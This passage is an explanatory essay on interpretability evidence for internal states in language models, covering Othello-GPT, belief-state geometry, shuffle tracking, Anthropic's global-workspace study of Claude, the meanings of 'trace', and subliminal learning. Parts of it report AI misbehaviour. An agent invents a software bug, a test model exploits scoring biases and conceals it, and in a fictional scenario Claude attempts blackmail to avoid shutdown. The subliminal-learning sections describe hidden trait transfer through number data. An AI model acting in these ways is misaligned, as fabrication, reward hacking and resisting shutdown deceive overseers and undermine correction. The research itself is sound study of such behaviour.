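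*MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of related games, each with its own starting board, rule for legal moves and rule for updating the board. The same moves can lead to different boards in different games, so a good control task could be to label the positions by the rules of a game that the model has never encountered. If a probe did just as well on those labels, it would be computing the board itself rather than reading it from the model's internal state.

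Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with the error rate of 0.01%, which concerns only the most probable move. A program that samples from the probabilities would make illegal moves much more often than one that always takes the top move.

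Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes can separate legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: moves to occupied squares, moves that capture nothing, and moves that would be legal for the other player. They leave open whether the patterns they found cause the mistakes. The model could make an illegal move because it represents the board incorrectly or because later layers use a correct representation incorrectly, and only the first would be misrepresentation. Illegal moves are most probable in the part of the game where Nanda and colleagues found the most shortcuts, so an incorrect representation of the board may not be the usual cause.

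### What a legal move shows

Someone who sees only Othello-GPT's moves has much less to go on. How far a legal move supports the claim that the model represents the board depends on how often it would make legal moves if it didn't:

new odds = old odds × P(legal move | board) ÷ P(legal move | rival mechanism)

Suppose the rival picks an empty square at random. At the start of the game, 4 of the 60 empty squares are legal, so the rival makes a legal move one time in 15, and a legal move multiplies the odds in favour of the board by about 15. Late in the game, perhaps 8 of the last 10 empty squares are legal, so a legal move multiplies the odds by only 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

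The result depends on which rival model we consider. A model that had memorised the four openings would always make a legal first move, so that move would not be evidence against memorisation. In the middle of the game, a rival that prefers empty squares next to the opponent's discs might move legally 70% of the time. Ten legal moves in a row would multiply the odds against it by (1 ÷ 0.7)¹⁰, or about 35, if the ten positions were independent. In the game with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a program can ignore the board and still almost always make a legal move, so ten legal moves would barely change the odds.

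The games that began with C5 ruled out memorised sequences, which would often have failed on them. But legal moves alone, however many, can't count against a mechanism that always finds legal moves without using the pattern that the probe found. The interventions do count against it, because if the model had chosen its moves that way, changing the pattern would have left the moves suited to the original board, with about 2.7 errors per position instead of 0.12.

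### Whether representation is only a convenient description

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that Othello-GPT represents anything. The network multiplies and adds numbers, and we could fully describe the arithmetic without mentioning a board. On this view, "board" is a convenient label that researchers attach to some of the numbers. Harding describes, without endorsing it, a similar position: we could explain models by their input-output behaviour and by operations on vectors, but no explanation at a level between these would be true.

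*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an analogy in which two people are playing Othello and an onlooker who cannot see the board begins to call out legal moves. The players then find a grid of two sorts of seeds that shows their exact position. Suppose they swap one seed for the other sort, and the onlooker's next calls fit the changed grid. Anyone who treats the grid as a board can predict those calls from the rules of Othello, whereas a sceptic who sees only seeds would have to study the onlooker in detail to predict them.

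Li and colleagues' intervention is the same test, and it worked even on boards that no game could produce. The arithmetic also predicts the results, but someone has to carry it out for each case, whereas the board predicts them all with one short set of rules. This is hard to explain if the label is arbitrary. The test also answers Ramsey's complaint, since most activations that affect the output would fail it.

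The sceptic has a better point about what the model represents. The 60 tokens are arbitrary symbols. If someone had shuffled the names of the squares before training, neighbouring names would no longer belong to neighbouring squares, but the data would have been equivalent and the model could have learned an equivalent code. A program generated the random games without a physical board, by keeping track of 64 squares and using them to pick legal moves. The experiments show that Othello-GPT has internal variables that match the program's and do the same job. It is fair to call these variables a board if the word refers to this structure rather than to a physical board.

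Ordinary language is also much harder to study than a game with 64 squares. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already described a way to probe and modify what a language model encodes about a situation in a text, and Li and colleagues say its evidence shows at least a weak encoding. In Othello, researchers know every variable in advance and can check each one against the rules. To look for a representation of "this approach has failed", they would first have to decide what counts as an approach.

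## Emergent state

Giving up an approach may be a condition of the whole computation, with no representation involved. Such a condition would affect whatever the model writes next, much as the temperature of a gas affects its pressure on every wall of its container, although nothing in the gas represents that temperature. People often call such a condition an emergent state, and they use the word "emergent" in two ways.

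The word "emergent" has two senses. In the first, something is emergent if a model learned it without anyone programming it. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is emergent in this sense, as is nearly everything else a trained network computes. In the second, which comes from physics, something is emergent if it exists only at a coarser level than the parts. A single molecule has a speed but no temperature, because temperature depends on the average energy of very many molecules. An emergent state must be emergent in both senses, which makes it a coarse variable that nobody programmed into the model.

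### Three tests

Let a stand for a model's activations, E for a coarse variable that someone computes from them, and Y for the part of the model's later behaviour they want to predict, given the same later input. E is an emergent state with respect to Y if it passes three tests:

- Many realisations: many different activation patterns give the same value of E.
- Screening off: once we know E, the finer detail in a hardly improves our predictions, so P(Y | E, a) ≈ P(Y | E).
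- Control: if someone changes E, then Y changes to whatever normally goes with the new value.

Suppose a small network has three activations and its later layers use only their sum. The patterns (4, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both add up to 3, so they produce the same output. Once the sum is known, the individual activations don't help predict the output, and raising the sum to 5 has the same effect whether 2 is added to the first activation or the last. The sum therefore passes all three tests. The first activation alone fails screening off, because knowing that it is 4 doesn't determine the output. The full list of three activations does determine the output, but it fails the test of many realisations because only one pattern matches it.

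The result depends on the choice of Y. For example, a room's temperature predicts whether an ice cube will melt but not which molecule will hit the window next.

Unlike a representation, an emergent state does not have to be about anything. If a model is stuck repeating one sentence, some coarse variable in its activations might predict that the loop will continue, and changing that variable might end the loop. The variable would describe the model's own activity and could not be right or wrong about anything. A representation can also fail the tests for an emergent state. Othello-GPT's code for the disc on B1 can be wrong about the game, but on its own it predicts little about the next move.

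An emergent state also differs from an input-output regularity, such as a model answering Spanish questions in Spanish. Someone who knows only the regularity can change the output only by changing the input. To show that an internal state produces the regularity, they have to keep the input the same and change something inside the model.

### Why states are approximate

Because of the injectivity theorem, defining a state as an exact hidden vector would put every context in its own state. A useful definition has to group some contexts whose hidden vectors differ.

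Rounding a variable computed from the vectors gives separate classes, but grouping vectors that are merely close together doesn't, for the same reason as with probabilities. If E is the sum of the three activations rounded to the nearest whole number, every pattern has exactly one value of E. The drawback is that sums of 2.49 and 2.51 give different values of E although the network processes them almost identically. One can also leave E unrounded and accept that it varies continuously.

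Researchers therefore have to choose the variable, the behaviour they want to predict and the error they will tolerate. Whether the variable predicts that behaviour within that error is then a question of fact.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

Suppose someone tosses one of two biased coins out of sight and calls out the results. Coin A lands heads 20% of the time and coin B 80%. After each toss, the person switches coins with probability 0.1.

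A listener who starts out undecided hears "heads". The probability of coin A and heads is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and that of coin B and heads is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so the probability that it was coin A is 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.20. The person may have switched since, so the probability that coin A comes next is 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.26. The same two steps after each toss give:

| Heard so far | Coin A next | Coin B next | Heads next |
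|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| heads, heads | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The coins are an example of a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. For any such process, the rule for updating a belief η after token x is

η′ = ηT(x) ÷ (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

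where row i, column j of the matrix T(x) is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. For heads, the rows of T are (0.18, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.72). A belief of (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0.13, 0.37), and dividing by the total of 0.50 gives (0.26, 0.74), as before.

The listener can forget the tosses, because the belief contains everything in them that helps predict later ones. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues asked whether a network trained only to predict the next token also forms such beliefs. The main process they studied has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. A belief then consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The beliefs an ideal observer could reach form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

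The small network had four layers and 64 numbers in the residual stream, according to a blog post with the same title. The researchers ran it on all possible inputs, recorded the residual stream after the last layer, and fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers to the three probabilities. They plotted the results and saw the fractal.

The researchers ran controls because a flexible enough fit might produce almost any shape. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the contexts, the fit put every point at the centre of the triangle. The detailed pattern was also missing early in training.

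A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. One observer might know that the first random bit comes next, and another that the second does. Both give 0 and 1 equal chances for the next bit, but they make different predictions about the bits after it. A network that tracked only the next token could treat these beliefs as the same, but the trained network represented them differently. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for 31%. The researchers could recover this pattern only by combining all the layers. The last layer can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token, because later positions can still read them from earlier layers.

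These beliefs pass the test of many realisations, since many activation patterns cluster around each one. For an ideal observer, they pass the screening-off test by definition. A network that predicts almost as well as possible should gain little from other details, though this is inferred rather than measured. Whether the beliefs pass the control test remains open. Shai and colleagues write that they established that the beliefs are present, but did not directly test whether the network updates them as the rule describes.

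They also mention a hand-built network that predicts the second process perfectly, though no linear map can recover the beliefs from it. A failed linear probe would therefore not prove that a model lacks them. These processes have only three to five hidden states. For ordinary language, beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could hold them only in compressed form.

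### Two ways to track a shuffle

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas intervened on the activations as well as reading them. They trained language models, mostly the small model Pythia-160M, to follow up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The model reads only the shuffles and has to give the order after each one. For example, if the objects start as ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA.

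The models learned one of two methods that take fewer layers than updating the order one shuffle at a time. Updating that way would take about 100 layers for 100 shuffles, because each update needs the result of the previous one from a lower layer.

The associative algorithm uses the fact that two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle. In the first layer, each position combines its own shuffle with the one before it. The next layer combines pairs into fours, and the one after that fours into eights, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles. At position 8, the second layer contains the combined effect of shuffles 5 to 8, which is not the order of the objects at any point. The model works out the order separately at each position instead of carrying it from one to the next.

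The parity-associative algorithm first computes whether the whole sequence of shuffles amounts to an odd or even number of swaps. Starting from ABC, an even number leads to ABC, BCA or CAB, and an odd number leads to one of the other three orders. A few layers can compute this parity for any sequence up to the training length, because they only have to count the odd shuffles. The model then finds which of the three orders with that parity is correct by combining stretches of shuffles, much as the associative algorithm does.

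To tell the algorithms apart, the researchers copied a sequence and changed the copy's first shuffle. They ran the model on the copy, but at one layer they replaced the activations from the start up to some position with those from the original. Then they checked whether the model gave the original answer. In associative models, they had to restore more positions at deeper layers, because information about the first shuffle had already moved towards the end. The other models behaved the same way if the two sequences had the same final parity. If the parities differed, these models' answers had the wrong parity unless the researchers also restored the final position, which had already stored the copy's parity.

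The other evidence was consistent with this. Linear probes could read the parity from fairly early layers in the parity-associative models, but only from the last layer, or not at all, in the associative ones. The parity-associative models had early attention heads that focused on odd shuffles. On sequences longer than those in training, they also got the parity right up to a greater length than the order, whereas associative models began to get both wrong at the same length.

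Li, Guo and Andreas caution that although each algorithm should produce these signs, the signs don't prove that the model uses exactly that algorithm. The signs do make step-by-step updating very unlikely. In some cases, which of the two algorithms a model learned depended only on the order of its training data. The researchers could also push models towards the parity-associative algorithm by training them on parity first.

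Both kinds of model give the same answers up to about the training length, and every answer has a parity, so an outside observer could track parity for either kind. Only the parity-associative models seem to represent parity as a separate internal variable. Many of their activation patterns share a parity, and disturbing that variable produces answers with the wrong parity. Knowing the parity makes finer detail unnecessary only for predicting whether the final order is odd or even, because with five objects it still leaves 60 possible orders.

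### A shared workspace

Models trained on one small task might have unusually tidy states. Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that Anthropic released in July 2026, looked for something similar in Claude models. The experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant" comes from this study.

The researchers wanted to find activations that make a model ready to mention a concept, whether or not it does so. For each layer ℓ, they computed

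J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens measures how much a small change to the residual stream at position t would change the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. It is named after the Jacobian, a matrix of such rates of change. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying the average by the final weight matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some point. The J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by adding a small number of these directions, usually up to 25.

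The name "workspace" comes from a theory that the human brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space plays a similar role in Claude's middle layers.

For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that suggested the same intermediate in different ways. They split the resulting pattern into a part inside the J-space, usually 10–15% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed. This is good evidence of control. It also comes close to a test of screening off, because the rest has little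 effect once the J-space part is fixed. But the experiment covers only the pattern for one concept, not all of the model's activations.

In another experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So "Spanish" in the J-space controls Claude's answers to questions about the language but not the language Claude writes in. Without the swap, someone who saw only inputs and outputs would see the same pattern in both tasks, with a Spanish passage leading to Spanish-related output.

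The researchers also replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations changed in proportion to the mixture. Starting a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched sharply at some threshold. Many different mixtures produced nearly the same activations, so the network itself was doing some coarse-graining.

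Finally, they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position across a range of layers. Removing them across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate almost to zero, but hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps take over work that the J-space would otherwise do.

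### Disputes about the workspace

Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) notes that the study by Gurnee and colleagues uses the word "conscious" over 200 times. They mean access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and report, and take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. They also don't claim that Claude has the brain's full architecture.

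Anthropic published commentary it had invited from outside experts as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the workspace in the brain, call the finding a landmark. They welcome the experiment with mixed countries, but think it has not yet been fully demonstrated that information enters the workspace in language models suddenly and all-or-nothing, as it does in humans. They also note that a single forward pass has none of the feedback loops that sustain the brain's workspace.

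In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that the stream has the full structure the theory describes, including specialised modules. They find strong evidence for the weakest claim but are not convinced that the representations form a unified stream. The J-space directions might have wide effects only because the lens selects directions that influence the output.

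In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, a co-author of the work on Othello-GPT's linear code, agrees that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory. Nanda replicated the paper's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but considers the lens an imperfect way to read this memory because many concepts don't correspond to a single token. Nanda takes no strong view on the comparison with the brain.

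The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel also argues that the study keeps little of the original theory beyond what naturally comes with being able to report something.

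Hoel's objection has some force against the comparison with consciousness. The lens picks out directions that lead to words, so they unsurprisingly affect what the model reports, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The objection is much weaker against the claim that concepts in the J-space control later reasoning. The definition does not guarantee that swapping "Spanish" for "French" will change the author Claude names while leaving its own Spanish intact. The candidates for emergent states are the individual contents, such as "Spanish", and they could pass the tests even if the J-space as a whole is not a unified workspace.

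### Mood, persona and intention

People also describe models as being in a mood, playing a persona or having an intention. The workspace study contains some evidence about each:

| | Many realisations | Screening off | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | for emotion concepts | open | open |
| Persona | for playing a character | open | for one trait |
| Intention | for simple plans | open | for simple plans |

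A mood should last for a while and affect many kinds of behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues, cited by Gurnee and colleagues, found that the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the model's own Assistant persona. So reading "panic" from a model's activations doesn't show that the model is panicking. In one software session, Claude failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, and "panic" appeared in the lens at the comma where it changed course. One word at one comma is weak evidence of a mood. To show that there was one, researchers would have to change the variable and find matching changes in behaviour unrelated to the bug.

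The part of a model's usual persona that is in its weights is not part of its state, but a persona that depends on the conversation can be. When the researchers told Claude to play one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet, the words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the lens at the start of its turn, which they did not do when Claude played itself. These words show that Claude is playing someone else, but not which character it is playing.

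Shai and colleagues suggest treating the different users in the training data as separate processes, so that a model has to infer which one it is dealing with, much as the listener infers which coin is in use. A persona could be a belief of this kind about who is writing. If so, screening off predicts that two system prompts describing the same character in different words should have nearly the same effect on later answers.

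The best evidence of control concerns honesty, a single trait rather than a whole persona. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles if someone interrupted it and asked. They tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. The training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25.

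The clearest experiment on intention gave Claude a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Claude had to decide whether to repeat or switch and answer with one letter. The lens showed words like "repeat" after "happy" and "switch" after "sad". When the researchers swapped these plans without changing the prompt, Claude's choice flipped in both cases. Because they swapped the plan and not the emotion, the result is evidence about intention rather than mood. The experiment is also the study's closest example of giving up an approach, though there were only two options and the prompt named both.

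The evidence for longer-lasting intentions is less direct. One test model had learned to exploit biases in the programs that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of its replies, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even for ordinary questions, such as 17 times 23. It showed neither word in a comparison model. The words could reflect a hidden aim, or only the test model's knowledge about its training.

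Even a successful intervention may not show which internal state produced a behaviour. In a fictional scenario where Claude could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, it never tried to in 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it tried in 13. The intervention had altered Claude's recognition that the scenario was artificial, so the change in behaviour doesn't show that the researchers had found an intention to blackmail.

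## What "trace" means

Gurnee and colleagues could look for an intention in Claude's activations and change it there. Someone who has only the finished text must infer the intention from any effect it had on the text. People call such an effect a "trace", but they also use the word for several other things.

### Four uses of the word

To a programmer, an execution trace is a log of the steps a program takes. For example, a program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n with a loop and print the running total after each addition. For n = 4 it prints 1, 3, 6, 10, and each number appears because the program has just computed it. Another program could compute the answer with the formula n(n + 1)/2 and then print the same four numbers, but its printout would not be a log of how it got the answer.

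In the theory of concurrent processes, which deals with programs and machines that run side by side and interact, a trace is a sequence of observable events. Brown and Smith, in *Implementing CSP and VCR Tracing*, define it as a record of all the events a process has engaged in. In one of their examples, two processes share an event *a*, then one performs *b* and *c* while the other performs *d* and *e*. A trace of the pair might be *a*, *b*, *d*, *c*, *e*, which doesn't show which process performed which event. Llorens, Oliver and Silva, in *Tracking CSP computations*, describe a richer record, called a track, that ties each event to the part of the program that caused it. A language model's text is always a trace in the sense of a sequence of events, even if it is gibberish, because each token counts as an event.

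In everyday language, a trace is an effect that an event leaves behind, such as a footprint in wet sand. The footprint's length and depth depend on who walked there, so it is evidence about that person even if they didn't mean to leave a record.

"Reasoning trace" is a name for reasoning tokens. Like any text, they are a sequence of events. We need experiments to determine whether they are also a log of the computation and what footprints of it they contain, because we can't infer either from the name.

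### Two drinks machines

The lecture notes *Equivalences of concurrent programs* compare two vending machines, S and T. When a customer inserts a euro, S settles on tea or coffee without showing which, and the customer can then get only that drink. T keeps both options open until the customer picks one. Both machines allow the same two complete sequences of events:

euro, tea, collect

euro, coffee, collect

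*Topics in Concurrency* (Winskel, 2019) calls two processes trace equivalent if they have the same set of traces, so S and T are trace equivalent. They still differ internally, because S has already made its choice just after the euro goes in and T has not.

A customer can tell T from S by always asking for tea. T serves it every time, so a single failure to serve tea shows that the machine is S. If S picks each drink with equal probability, the chance that it serves ten teas in a row is 1 in 1,024. No trace records the failure, because a trace contains only the events that happened.

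Whether two machines have the same output therefore depends on what an observer can record. *The Linear Time* (van Glabbeek, 1990) compares eleven standards for judging whether two processes behave alike. For some, the observer can block certain actions and note when the machine halts. For others, the machine lights a lamp for each action it is ready to perform. The lamps would distinguish S from T, because after the euro S would light one lamp and T two.

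Yodaiken (2026), in *Formal Methods, Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra*, discusses a similar pair of machines, which the computer scientist Robin Milner used to argue for a stricter notion of equality than the one he found in standard automata theory. Yodaiken replies that the machines look alike only because Milner treated them as devices that accept or reject a string. If each state also displays the actions possible in it, the machines' outputs differ.

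Next-token probabilities do the job of the lamps in a language model, since they also cover the words it did not write.

### When a feature of the output is evidence

Claims about what a model was "thinking" usually depend on traces in the sense that a footprint is a trace. Such a trace is a feature of the output that would probably have differed if the internal process had differed. To use it as evidence, an observer also has to know something about how it depends on the process.

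Suppose a novel exists in two editions, and a translator has used one of them. Before opening the translation, a reader thinks either edition equally likely. A certain word appears in 90% of translations from the first edition and in 30% of translations from the second. If the reader finds the word, then

P(first edition | word) = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, so the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1. This is the calculation used earlier for Othello-GPT's legal moves. The word's absence would also be evidence, lowering the probability of the first edition to 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 12.5%.

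If the word appears in 90% of translations from each edition, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%, no matter how striking the word is.

A reader who has never compared the editions can find the same word and learn nothing from it. The word still depends on the edition, but the reader doesn't know in which direction or by how much.

The blog post *Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content* gives a rough example of how one text can be better evidence for some observers than for others. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote prose using five methods of reasoning, with instructions that made all the texts look alike. One method was Socratic reasoning, which proceeds by questions. Another language model, reading only the text, recognised 28% of the Socratic texts, when guessing would give 20%. A classifier based on word frequencies recognised 45%, and one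 based on measurements of attention and the KV cache recognised about 65%. The exact figures deserve little weight, because there were only 18 Socratic texts and, across all five methods, the word frequencies did almost as well as the internal measurements.

### Logs, reports and testimony

The translator might keep a diary of the pages translated each day and the edition used. The diary is a log if each entry was written on the day of the work. The translator might also write in the preface, "I worked from the first edition." That sentence is a report, because its ordinary meaning is a claim about how the translation was made.

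A reader who believes the preface because they trust the translator treats it as testimony, which is reasonable only if the translator knew which edition they were translating and was willing to tell the truth. The telltale word would be evidence even if the translator were dishonest or didn't know that a second edition existed.

A report can also be a trace. Suppose translators who used the first edition are more likely to mention that edition in the preface than translators who used the second. Then a preface that mentions it raises the probability that the translator used the first edition, just as the telltale word does, and the reader doesn't have to trust the translator.

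A false report can still be informative. If translators who worked from a pirated copy tend to insist at length that they used the first edition, such insistence is evidence of piracy. A true report may also provide no evidence. If every translator claims to have used the first edition, the claim doesn't change the probability that a given translator did, even when it is true.

The same applies to text that looks like a log. A backup program might print "backup complete" every night, whether or not it has copied anything. The line is true on most nights, but it doesn't help anyone find the nights when the backup failed.

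### Numbers that pass on a preference

In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another by training on apparently unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. A system prompt tells the "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
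2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The "student", which starts as the same model without the prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different questions and collecting 100 answers to each.

One model, Qwen2.5-7B, included "wolf" in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it included "wolf" in up to 50.4% of its answers when it had its standard system prompt.

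Cloud and colleagues offered a partial explanation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that they showed that training on the teacher's output, under suitable conditions, moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction. A toy model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Suppose its score for a certain number is a + b, its fondness for owls is b, and both weights start at 0. Raising b to 1 makes the teacher fond of owls and also raises its number score to 1.

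The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only to match the teacher's number score. Both weights affect the score equally, so gradient descent changes them equally and stops at a = b = 0.5. The student now gives the correct number score and has half the teacher's fondness for owls. But if the student computed the number score as a − b, training on the same data would stop at a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, leaving the student less fond of owls than it was at the start.

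Cloud and colleagues also failed to pass traits between models that started from different random weights. They could not detect the trait by asking other language models to examine the numbers, or by putting many examples into a model's context.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, conclude that the numbers are meaningless on their own but informative to a student that shares the teacher's accidental internal connections. A meaningful connection, by contrast, might lead a cat-loving model to write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. To test this conclusion, they added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, expecting it to weaken meaningful connections and create accidental ones. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran only one version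 of this test and say it doesn't prove that noise drives the effect in unaltered models.

For their other main result, they gave some teachers a preference for cats by adding a vector to the residual stream at one layer instead of using a prompt. Training on these teachers' numbers shifted the student's activations in the direction of that vector, most strongly at the same layer. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak. The numbers were therefore evidence of both the preference and where in the network the researchers had intervened.

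### Which students can pick it up

Tang and colleagues found that shared starting weights help a great deal but are not necessary. They trained many students under different conditions and compared them with control students, which had trained on numbers from a model without the preference. Most of their models were versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
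|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the animal, compared with a matching control. The medians leave out the less successful students, so they overstate the typical effect between different models. Still, far more students beat every control than chance would explain. This counts against the view that transfer requires the same starting weights, which Hadley and Gultepe share.

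The effect depends on the training method. LoRA is a common method that adjusts a model by training a small add-on instead of all its weights. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They call the effect an artifact of LoRA, but Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia-160M while training all the weights. Nief and colleagues also saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe got Llama 3.1 8B to name the teacher's animal almost every time.

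The result also depends on the system prompt. The student that reached 50.4% for "wolf" was trained and tested with a system prompt that introduced it as Qwen. When the test used an empty system prompt instead, the figure was 12.9%. When the prompt introduced the student as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure rose as high as 97.9%. A tester who used the wrong prompt might have concluded that the numbers had passed on almost nothing.

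Tang and colleagues then asked what in the numbers carries the preference. They counted how often the teacher began a reply with each number, then built new sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers and any connection with the prompt. In Pythia, students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference, but in four OLMo models they acquired only 5% to 36%. In earlier experiments on GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the order probably matters more in some models than in others.

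If a teacher's preference affects how often it produces each number, a person could detect the preference by counting. Suppose the number 87 makes up 1.2% of the numbers from an owl-loving teacher and 1.0% of those from the ordinary model. A reply of ten numbers that contains 87 once multiplies the odds in favour of the owl-loving teacher by only about 1.18. If 87 appears 1,200 times in 100,000 numbers, the factor is about 180 million, provided the numbers are independent. To identify the teacher this way, the person would need to know both percentages, which they could estimate from samples of each model's output, but they wouldn't need to find anything about owls in the text.

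A student can also fail to pick up a trace that is present. Tang and colleagues used versions of Pythia-160M from different points in its original training. When the teacher was based on the version at step 85,000, students based on later versions learned a stronger preference from its numbers than a student based on the same version did. The numbers depended on the teacher's preference in both cases, but the earlier student was worse at learning from them.

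The teacher's probabilities can be more informative than its numbers. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token in ordinary text, and a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is partly easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the probabilities include those for animal names. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most probable tokens, excluding animal names made the transfer much weaker.

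### A planned rhyme

The number sequences contain evidence that no reader would notice, whereas a poem can seem carefully planned and still be almost no evidence of planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

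A model could write this line by improvising, getting as far as "starving" and only then finding a word that rhymes and makes sense. It could also produce the same couplet by planning, choosing "rabbit" before the line begins and writing towards it.

The likelihood ratio might not be exactly 1, because an improviser should sometimes reach the end of a line with no suitable rhyme. If a planner rhymed 95% of the time and an improviser 80%, twenty rhymed couplets would multiply the odds of planning by (0.95 ÷ 0.80)²⁰, or about 31. But nobody knows how often an improvising version of Claude would rhyme, so a reader can't do this calculation with real figures.

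Lindsey and colleagues built a partial substitute for the network out of 30 million components, many of which respond to a recognisable word or idea. Components for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected to find improvisation. Because the substitute only approximates Claude, they tested this finding on the model itself.

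Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and adding "green" changed the ending. The same intervention at any other position had no effect. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words that led up to the ending, so that they suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. After a line about moonlight, for example, Claude originally wrote of "the peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote of "the meadow's verdant green".

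This is good evidence that Claude planned these lines. But the researchers found components for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They may have missed some plans, or Claude may sometimes improvise. A reader who knows about the experiment has more reason to think Claude planned a new couplet, but the couplet itself still adds very little evidence.

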